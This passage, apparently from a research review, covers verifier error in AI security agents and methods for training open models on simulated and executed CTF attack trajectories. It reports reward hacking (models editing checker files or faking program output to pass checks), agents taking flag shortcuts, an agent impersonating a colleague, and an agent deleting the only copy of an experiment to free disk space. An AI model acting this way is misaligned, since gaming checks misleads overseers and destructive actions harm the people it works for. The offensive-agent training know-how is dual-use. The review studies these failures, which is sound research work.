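The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything within N attempts, and a/s is the chance that an accepted result is right. The formula also holds if the agent makes all N attempts and then submits one of the accepted results at random. As N grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the highest success rate that more attempts can reach.

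For example, if an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts and the verifier accepts 90% of right results and 2% of wrong ones, then a = 0.045, s = 0.064, and the ceiling is about 70%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Ends with a right result | Ends with a wrong result | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| 50 | 92% | 68% | 29% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |

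Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, keeps rising towards 100%, but the success rate stalls because the verifier often accepts a wrong result before the agent produces a right one.

False accepts lower the success rate only slightly at first. If this verifier made none, success would be 37% after ten attempts and 90% after 50, so they lower it by three percentage points at ten attempts and 22 at 50. Iyengar proves that the loss can't exceed N times f, which is why a verifier can look almost perfect in a small trial and perform much worse in a long search.

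The best threshold for a verifier also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs software and a model that scores each repair. When the agent had only one attempt, submitting the repair only if it scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no others to submit. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better. This calculation treats submitting nothing as equally bad as submitting a wrong answer, but a maintainer who receives bug reports would usually prefer no report to a wrong one.

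### Why rare flaws make a verifier look worse

If the agent attacks better-protected software and succeeds on only 0.5% of its attempts, the same verifier has a precision ceiling of about 18%. The verifier itself has not changed, as the counts for 10,000 attempts show:

| | Agent succeeds 5% of the time | Agent succeeds 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
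| Wrong results accepted | 190 of 9,500 | 199 of 9,950 |
| Share of accepted results that are right | 70% | 18% |

If 1 in 200 results is right instead of 1 in 20, the verifier accepts about as many wrong results but only a tenth as many right ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by t/f, where t is the share of right results accepted and f is the share of wrong results accepted. This ratio is 45, so odds of 1 to 19 become 45 to 19, and odds of 1 to 199 become 45 to 199.

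A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore make a verifier look more reliable than it would be on hard ones. On tasks that the agent solves half the time, 98% of the results this verifier accepts would be right. To reach a ceiling of 90% on harder tasks, it could accept no more than about 0.5% of wrong results at a success rate of 5%, and about 0.05% at a success rate of 0.5%. The success messages in Chen's audit of exploit scripts had a t/f of only about 1.1, so they would barely improve the odds at any success rate.

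In the extreme case, the software has no flaw that the agent can find, so every result the verifier accepts is false. After 50 attempts, there is a 64% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one false result. If the agent searches for long enough, it will almost certainly report one.

False rejects also matter if a verifier makes false accepts, because each rejected success gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong result that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never accepts wrong results, false rejects only delay success. In the first example, halving t lowers the ceiling from 70% to 54%, while halving f raises it to 83%. Making the verifier stricter helps only if it reduces false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

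These examples assume that the verifier is equally likely to err on every target, but real errors can be concentrated on a few. When Iyengar ran programs from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the public tests, the tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Suppose the 2% false-accept rate came entirely from 2% of targets, on which the verifier accepted anything. With enough attempts, the agent would then get a right result on about 98% of all targets, instead of 70%. To predict the ceiling, a developer therefore needs to know where the errors occur as well as their average rate.

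### Weak and strong agents

The idea of the ceiling comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier. They then checked the accepted programs with much more thorough tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt was above some models' ceiling, so those models could not have matched it even with unlimited attempts. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor original tests.

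The share of false accepts also grew with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent, because the tasks that remained were mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Of the tasks, 58% were easy and the rest were hard. The model solved easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that a program accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one accepted on the second attempt and 42% for one accepted on the third.

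When a false accept does harm, stopping early can therefore give better results. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program one point and subtracted a penalty for each false accept. With a penalty of four points, none of the four models they tested gained from more than five attempts, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The right penalty depends on the use. It is low for someone who tries an exploit on a private copy and discards it when it fails, and higher for a researcher who may lose maintainers' trust by sending them false reports.

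Iyengar later found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they are subtler. This seems to conflict with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two can both be true. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong model is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

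A verifier that gives scores can avoid part of this problem. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models scored wrong mathematics answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the difference disappeared. A test that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust. In either case, an error rate measured with one version of an agent may not apply to the next, so developers should measure it again whenever they change the agent.

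### When more judges don't help

A second check can raise the ceiling a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first example, suppose a second check also accepts 90% of right results, and a result must pass both. If their errors are independent, the ceiling rises from 70% to 99%. If the second check accepts half of the wrong results that got past the first, the ceiling rises to 81%. If both checks make exactly the same errors, it stays at 70%.

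Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

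where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never bring it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. These questions are often ambiguous even for people, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well models judge exploits. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence when the models did a different kind of task, comparing pairs of answers.

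A majority vote among judges can lower precision because it reinforces the majority verdict even when most judges make the same mistake. Iyengar shows that the ceiling on precision falls when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong results by a larger factor than that of right ones.

In one of Iyengar's invented examples, 60% of wrong answers are convincing and fool a judge 75% of the time, while the rest fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a large panel accepts nearly 60%, because the majority almost always accepts the convincing ones. Suppose every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the other 10%, so that voting doesn't change how many right answers are accepted. For an agent that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling then falls from 56% with a single judge to 50% with a large panel.

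Requiring a unanimous verdict from nine judges would instead raise the ceiling in this example to 93%, because each judge still rejects a convincing wrong answer a quarter of the time. It would not help with an error that every judge shares. In Agarwal's campaign, for example, ten reviewers all endorsed an OpenSSL flaw that did not exist.

Results with real judges are mixed. Iyengar compared a single judgment with a majority of nine, drawing on eight language models, for answers to mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions:

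| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Change in right answers accepted | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Tasks on which the ceiling fell or rose | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling, one judgment | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling, nine judgments | 71.7% | 63.8% |

On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so paying for the extra judgments gained nothing. On the science questions, most judges rejected most wrong answers, so the vote corrected individual judges' mistakes. A developer can find out which case applies by having several judges assess a sample of results already known to be right or wrong.

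Adding more tests helps little if they all rest on the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave a model a false premise about a task, then had it write tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and only a modest difference on another. In security work, a model that misunderstands a flaw may write both a wrong exploit and a test that confirms it. A different kind of check, such as running the exploit on the repaired software, is more likely to reveal the mistake than another opinion from a similar model.

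### Errors along an attack chain

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. The same calculation applies to a verifier's checks. Suppose an agent moves to the next step whenever a verifier accepts the current one, and 95% of accepted steps are truly complete. If the errors are independent, all ten steps of an attack are truly complete only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). With the 70% ceiling from the first example, that falls to 3%. For a 90% chance that all ten steps are truly complete, about 99% of accepted steps must be.

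In practice, errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a right one. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors, but the runs that do go wrong contain more of them. For example, if 5% of steps are wrong overall and a step is 12 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a right one, about 71% of ten-step runs contain no error, compared with 60% if errors were independent.

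An agent can also recover from a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. If attackers' agents recovered at the same rate, the ten-step attack would succeed about 72% of the time instead of 60%. Security tasks may differ, though, and an agent may not be able to go back on a real network.

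A later step can reveal an earlier mistake if it relies on the earlier result. If an agent wrongly believes that it has obtained an administrator's password, the login will fail. If it wrongly believes that it can run commands on a server, it won't be able to read a protected file there. Each of these steps is a good additional check because the evidence comes from the target, not from the agent's own account. If later steps exposed four in five of the false accepts and the agent repaired them, the share of sound steps would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance that the whole chain is sound from 60% to about 90%.

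A mistake stays hidden when later steps rely on the false claim without testing it. For example, an agent may wrongly record in its notes that a server runs a vulnerable version of a program, then plan around that and rate the risk in its final report without contacting the server again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse early errors like this and produce results that are consistent but wrong. A honeypot can also keep an error hidden by giving false replies that are consistent with each other. If the agent reaches its goal by another route, its success may seem to confirm a step that failed.

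False rejects are especially likely to stay hidden. When a verifier wrongly rejects a working break-in, the agent usually looks for another route and doesn't test whether the abandoned one would have worked.

Even when evidence of an error is available, agents often ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. Claude, a language model, labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with human annotators.

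In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Each turn of waiting was consistent with its belief that it had asked Alex, but the agent never tested that belief while it waited.

Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and tests exposed them. Agents that operated a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got stuck, because they received less useful feedback. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found no recovery in step-by-step accuracy after a first error, and recommends checking individual steps where this takes few resources, instead of waiting for the final result.

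That is harder when another language model does the checking. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model they trained for the purpose, did better. Using Scout to choose among several runs of the same agent raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains on two other benchmarks were about three percentage points or less.

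### How false accepts enter training data

Developers often build training data by running an agent many times and keeping the trajectories that a verifier accepts. The precision ceiling gives the share of good examples in that data. In the first case above, 19 of every 64 accepted trajectories are wrong, so about 30% of the training examples show failed attacks. When the agent succeeds only 0.5% of the time, that share rises to 82%. Running the agent for longer produces a larger dataset with the same share of errors.

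A low average can hide this problem. Suppose the agent succeeds on half its attempts at easy tasks and 0.5% of its attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of attempts at each. Only 6% of all accepted trajectories are wrong, because most of them are successes on easy tasks. But 82% of the accepted trajectories from hard tasks are wrong, and these are the examples the agent would have most to learn from. If the developer keeps one example per task to balance the dataset, 42% of the examples are wrong.

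Wrong examples can teach a model a trick if many of them use it, whereas unrelated failures teach it nothing consistent. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or fake by editing the files that defined and checked the puzzle. They collected about 16,000 trajectories from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. The model had cheated in about 1.2% of these, and the check could not remove them because the cheating had made them pass.

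The researchers then trained smaller models on this data and applied reinforcement learning with the same flawed check. Without the examples from o4-mini, six of eight models had not learned to cheat. With them, two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak. Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by overriding the check, while a model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle instead. Contamination doesn't affect every model equally, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even with the examples.

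Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. All three models started cheating earlier when the share was higher. In one model, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% whatever the starting share, while in the other two it stayed lowest with the 5% share.

Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers support the distinction between scattered errors and ones a model can learn to trigger. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with random verifier errors still improves, but more slowly, as long as t is greater than f. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write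 imitation program output with made-up answers, and its real success rate fell almost to zero. This collapse could happen even when the verifier made very few false accepts at the start.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and reached the same conclusion, that how often an error occurs at first matters less than whether a model can find and repeat it. But most of this research used mathematics problems and small models, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, so it is unknown how much contamination a security agent can tolerate.

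A model can also learn bad habits from trajectories whose final result is right. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then completed its task and passed the check. A developer who trains the next model on every successful run would train it to imitate that deletion.

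Checking the accepted trajectories again can be practical because there are few of them. In the first example, the verifier accepts 64 of every 1,000 attempts, so a slower check, such as a replay on a fresh copy or a review by a person, has to cover only those 64. If this second check rejected 90% of the wrong ones and kept 90% of the right ones, contamination would fall from 30% to about 4%. A check that missed the same errors as the original verifier would reduce contamination much less.

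## Can synthetic examples teach a model security work?

Developers can fine-tune an agent's model on examples of successful attacks to help it find more flaws. Few such examples existed in 2025, so researchers had other language models produce them.

### Why real examples are scarce

After a CTF competition, participants often publish writeups that explain how they solved a challenge. CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, has thousands of them. Like a worked solution in a textbook, a writeup gives the steps that led to the flag and usually omits most of the wrong guesses, error messages and abandoned ideas. Training a model only on writeups therefore gives it few examples of how to recover from a failed command.

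Rerunning old challenges would produce full trajectories, but most organisers keep their servers up only briefly and do little maintenance afterwards. Even an expert can need an hour to rebuild one challenge from its surviving files. This is easier in software engineering, because public repositories keep the code and its bug reports together. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Zero* that InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench all came without training tasks.

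The strongest models would produce good training examples, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train other models. The researchers therefore used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Cyber-Zero simulates the computer

Zhuo and colleagues created trajectories without running any challenges. They collected 6,188 writeups, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, and had a model fill in missing details such as the task description. Two copies of the open model DeepSeek-V3-0324 then worked through each challenge together. The first played the competitor, issuing commands with only the information a competitor would have. The second had the writeup and the flag, and wrote what a Linux terminal might print in reply.

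When the player got stuck, the simulated terminal could add a short hint. Without hints, the player rarely reached the flag. The researchers told the player to present any hint as its own idea, and to make mistakes on purpose so that the trajectories would include failures and recoveries.

The researchers kept a trajectory if the player submitted the correct flag, the format matched a real agent's, and another model judged the result consistent with the writeup. After they removed trajectories that were too long for their hardware, 9,464 remained.

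### CTF-Dojo runs the challenges

The same team took the opposite approach in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). They started from 658 challenges in an archive kept by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. A language model wrote the configuration files needed to run each one in an isolated container, which took half a second per challenge on average. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed the automatic checks in all three trials.

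DeepSeek-V3-0324 and another open model, Qwen3-Coder, then attacked the challenges, with six attempts each. Two measures increased the number of successes:

- **Writeups as hints.** The researchers had matching writeups for 150 challenges. They removed the flags and gave the rest to the agent, then deleted the writeup from the finished trajectory. In a test with six models, hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217.
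- **Varied environments.** Changing details such as file locations and network ports between attempts raised the number of challenges that DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved within four attempts from 156 to 217. Some of this gain may have come from replacing faulty setups with working ones.

The agents produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate. This left 486 trajectories from 274 challenges.

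### Scores before and after training

Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both tested their models on the 323 benchmark challenges that the projects could get to work. The average in the table counts every challenge equally, so NYU CTF Bench, with 192 challenges, has the most influence.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Average |
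|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| With Cyber-Zero | 64.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 23.2% |
| With CTF-Dojo | 53.8% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 20.1% |
| With Cyber-Zero | 73.6% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| With CTF-Dojo | 71.4% | 5.7% | 17.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| With Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
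| With CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |

Every trained model beat its untrained version on all three benchmarks. For the largest model, Cyber-Zero raised the number of solved challenges from 71 to 108. The gap between Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo at that size is only five challenges, which could easily be chance. The Cybench scores are also imprecise, since a rise from 5.0% to 17.5% means seven solved challenges instead of two.

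The largest Cyber-Zero model solved 108 of the 323 challenges, while its teacher, DeepSeek-V3-0324, solved 98. Both solved 75 on InterCode-CTF. The trained model solved 26 on NYU CTF Bench, compared with its teacher's 12, but did worse on Cybench, solving seven to its teacher's 11. It probably did better overall because the hints let the training data include successes that the teacher would not have achieved alone.

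The Cyber-Zero data also helped two other groups of models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct gained between 4.6 and 10.8 percentage points on average. The second group was SWE-agent-LM models, which had already been trained for software engineering. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, solved nothing at first because it often failed to follow the instructions. After training on the data, it solved 46.2% of InterCode-CTF.

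A jump from zero suggests that part of what the model learned was how to act as an agent, as well as how to find flaws. Untrained models often got stuck repeating a command. On InterCode-CTF, Qwen3-8B issued the same command three times in a row in 36.0% of its attempts, and Cyber-Zero training reduced this to 11.1%. Both training sets follow the format of the ENIGMA scaffold, and the tests used ENIGMA+, a faster version of it. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with that scaffold and could shrink with a different one.

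### Quantity, variety and realism

More data helped in both projects. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trajectories from only 10% of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the untrained model. When trained on trajectories from all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. Using three trajectories per writeup instead of one raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%.

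With CTF-Dojo, the average score of Qwen3-32B rose almost linearly as the number of trajectories grew from zero to 486. Using two teachers also helped a little. The model averaged 29.4% when it learned only from Qwen3-Coder and 31.3% when it learned only from DeepSeek-V3-0324. Learning from both raised the average to 31.9%, which is two more challenges than with DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone.

None of these tests fully separates variety from quantity, because adding challenges, trajectories per challenge or teachers always made the dataset larger. To isolate variety, the researchers would have to keep the number of trajectories fixed and change only how many challenges they came from.

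How the researchers simulated a trajectory mattered more than any of this. In one experiment, they had a model write the whole session in a single response instead of having a player and a terminal take turns. The resulting trajectories were shorter and contained few errors. Qwen3-8B trained on them scored 25.3% on InterCode-CTF, far below its untrained score of 41.8%, and solved nothing on the other two benchmarks. It got stuck in loops in about three-quarters of its attempts. Training on bad synthetic data can therefore make a model worse, even when every example ends with the right flag.

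Training can also make a model's attempts too similar, as happened when Wei and colleagues trained a model for longer on its own 33 successes. The Cyber-Zero data did not cause this problem in tests of up to five attempts per challenge, where the trained 8B and 14B models stayed ahead of the untrained ones on all three benchmarks.

### What simulation can get wrong

A language model that imitates a terminal writes plausible output based on whatever the writeup quotes. It can't run the tools needed to analyse a compiled program or factor a large number, so if the player tries something the writeup doesn't cover, the model has to invent the result. It may report success for a command that would actually fail, which teaches the agent a false technique, or failure for one that would work, which teaches the agent to abandon a good idea.

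The flag is weak evidence here because the model that invents the output also controls when the flag appears. Another model compares each trajectory with its writeup and can reject one that departs from the known solution, but it doesn't run the commands either.

Still, the trained agents did better in real environments, so the invented output can't have been mostly misleading. But a model seems to learn less from a simulated trajectory than from an executed one. Qwen3-14B scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF after training on ten per cent of the Cyber-Zero data, roughly 950 trajectories, and 71.4% after training on only 486 executed trajectories from CTF-Dojo. This isn't a clean comparison, since the challenges and one of the teachers also differed. Simulation makes up for the difference by producing more trajectories, which it can do because it needs only a writeup and no working copy of the challenge.

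In both methods, the finished trajectory shows an agent arriving at the right idea but leaves out the hint that led it there. A model that imitates this might learn to commit to a theory without evidence. For CTF-Dojo, two of the researchers read a random 20% of the trajectories to check that the agent's reasoning did not repeat the writeup.

### What filtering by success loses

CTF-Dojo avoids invented output, but it can only teach what its teachers managed to do. Neither teacher solved 384 of the 658 challenges, even with 12 attempts between them and some hints. The losses were uneven:

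| Type of challenge | Available | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) | 123 | 52 (42%) |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 (42%) |
| Web | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| Binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program) | 163 | 20 (12%) |

Binary exploitation made up a quarter of the challenges but only 7% of those solved, while cryptography made up half of those solved. The training data therefore had few examples of the problems the teachers found hardest. Stronger teachers would help, but perhaps not enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers tested but did not use as a teacher, solved only 20.9% of the binary exploitation challenges even when given hints.

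Cyber-Zero loses less this way because its simulated terminal has the solution and can guide the player through a hard challenge. But nobody can be sure that the simulated steps would work on the hardest challenges.

Filtering by the flag can also keep examples that teach the wrong lesson. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises this concern about CTF-Dojo, whose filter doesn't check how the agent obtained the flag. The paper's own audit covered 1,435 attempts by six current models on four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the record showed an exploit for only 62–87% of the recovered flags. In other cases, for example, the agent had read an exposed flag or recalled one from its training.

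A model that submits a flag without a recorded exploit hasn't always cheated. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that in 115 of these the model had worked it out. If CTF-Dojo's data resembled the audited attempts, between 63 and 185 of its 486 trajectories would lack a demonstrated exploit. The true number could be quite different, since CTF-Dojo's models and challenges differed from those in the audit.

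To identify such trajectories, a reviewer has to follow the whole attempt, because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another. A simple filter that looked for suspicious commands marked 28% of the flags with a recorded exploit and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. As with other false examples in filtered data, the harm depends on whether the shortcuts form a pattern that the model can learn.

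### Had the models seen the test?

A model may score well on a challenge because its training data included the solution. Cyber-Zero excluded every writeup from the competitions that supplied the test challenges. CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks. Removing individual challenges is less strict, because other challenges from the same competition may rely on similar tricks.

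Neither step changes what the base model was originally trained on. The benchmark challenges and many of their solutions were public long before Qwen3 was trained. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version partly addresses this problem, since both share the same original training data. But fine-tuning may still have made the model better at recalling and using that data.

Published solutions may inflate agents' benchmark scores. In CTFusion, a study cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, which had no published solutions. The live challenges may also have been harder. In another test, web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

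### Two other specialised models

*xOffense* (2025) describes a penetration-testing system built around a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. The system completed 72.7% of its tasks and up to 79.2% of the subtasks. Several agents shared the work and could consult a library of attack techniques, so these figures don't show how much the training contributed.

Training for one kind of flaw can make a model worse at another. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write exploits from public information about known flaws. GPT-5.2 compared the results with published exploits and scored each out of 26. The average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 for flaws that let an attacker run code on another machine, but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 for path traversal, which gives access to files outside a permitted folder.

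The researchers did not run the exploits, so the scores don't show whether more of them worked. Of the 2.80-point gain, 0.87 points came from avoiding harmful side effects and only 0.26 from targeting the flaw more accurately. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, scored 10.44 on the code-execution flaws without this training, which is more than the smaller model scored after it.

### How current open models compare

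The Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo scores were strong for open models in 2025. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best result in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was 5.0%, with GPT-4. General open models have since improved greatly. On Cybench, the best Cyber-Zero model reached 20.0%, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, which had no special security training, solved 86.3% in Kassianik and colleagues' tests.

Results still depend heavily on the scaffold and budget. The audit of how agents get their flags allowed $3 per attempt, and the six current models it tested had a median score of 36% on Cybench and 79% on InterCode-CTF. Two of the six, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were open. The largest Cyber-Zero model scored 82.4% on InterCode-CTF, which would still look competitive, though that benchmark has the easiest challenges.

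Open models have also improved on real software. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several of them an hour per task on CyberGym, where agents reproduce known flaws. Without special training, Qwen 3.5 succeeded on 29.6% of tasks, GLM 5.2 on 43.3% and Kimi K2.7 on 51.7%. The best result in the original CyberGym paper was about 20%.

Specialised training still made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on executed trajectories for reproducing and repairing real flaws, and on security questions and answers. The resulting model, OpenAegis, succeeded on 58.1% of the CyberGym tasks, almost twice the score of its base model. It also beat two larger models, Kimi K2.7 and its own teacher, GLM 5.2. Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher, at 83%.

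CyberFactory deals with some of the weaknesses of the earlier datasets. Its reproduction tasks use the patched-version test instead of a flag. When selecting flaws from the CVE catalogue, the researchers dropped those that models could already reproduce directly, which keeps easy tasks from filling the dataset. The teacher received a written procedure for analysing flaws. With it, GLM 5.2 succeeded on 46.5% of CyberGym tasks in 15 minutes, against 43.3% in an hour without it. OpenAegis never received the procedure but learned to follow much of it from the trajectories.

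Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test material, because CyberFactory takes part of its training data from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, the two collections of flaws on which CyberGym is based. But the model also worked differently. Across all its attempts, OpenAegis built programs with AddressSanitizer 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen 3.5. Its success rate rose even as the share of attempts in which it submitted five or more candidate proofs to the verifier fell from 10.4% to 2.0%.

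## What does reinforcement learning on verified success add?

A model that learns only by imitation, like those Zhuo and colleagues trained with CTF-Dojo, makes no attempts of its own until the final test. When it makes a mistake that its teachers never made, it enters a situation that its examples don't cover, where further mistakes are likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes during training.

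### Learning from a group of attempts

The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same task. The check gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training software subtracts the group's average from each reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to label which actions mattered, because over many groups the useful ones appear more often in successes than in failures.

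If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this chance is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns little from most of its attempts.

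In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for finding the flag and smaller rewards for a correctly formatted answer and for code that ran without errors. On hard challenges, the model found the flag so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of working towards a solution. The researchers then trained it only on easy challenges. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) still describes the scarcity of successful attacks in realistic environments as the main open problem for this kind of training.

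Developers can also start with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning begins, or they can reward partial progress. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) hid eight flags on each practice machine, so an attempt that found two scored better than one that found none. Their software also regularly replaced the kinds of task the model solved most often.

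### Generated practice machines

Since old CTF challenges are hard to rebuild, some researchers generate new ones for training. Muzsai and colleagues wrote a generator that covers 50 types of cryptography challenge and fills in new keys and flags each time. They used it to produce 5,000 training challenges and solved at least one of each type by hand to confirm that the type was solvable.

The *unix-ctf* generator hides flags in places that only someone who knows the Unix operating system well would look, such as the metadata attached to a file. A language model invents each hiding technique and writes two scripts, one to hide the flag and one to recover it. The generator keeps the pair only if a search of the disk can't find the flag in plain text, which rules out trivial tasks, and the recovery script finds a new flag in a new folder, which rules out impossible ones.

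Of 750 attempts, 656 passed, and these covered 155 techniques after near-duplicates were removed. When the researchers instead followed an earlier system in which a model builds the whole machine, only 17.5% of the tasks worked. Most failures came from setting up the machine or its tests, which *unix-ctf* avoids by using the same prepared machine every time.

### A small model learns to become administrator

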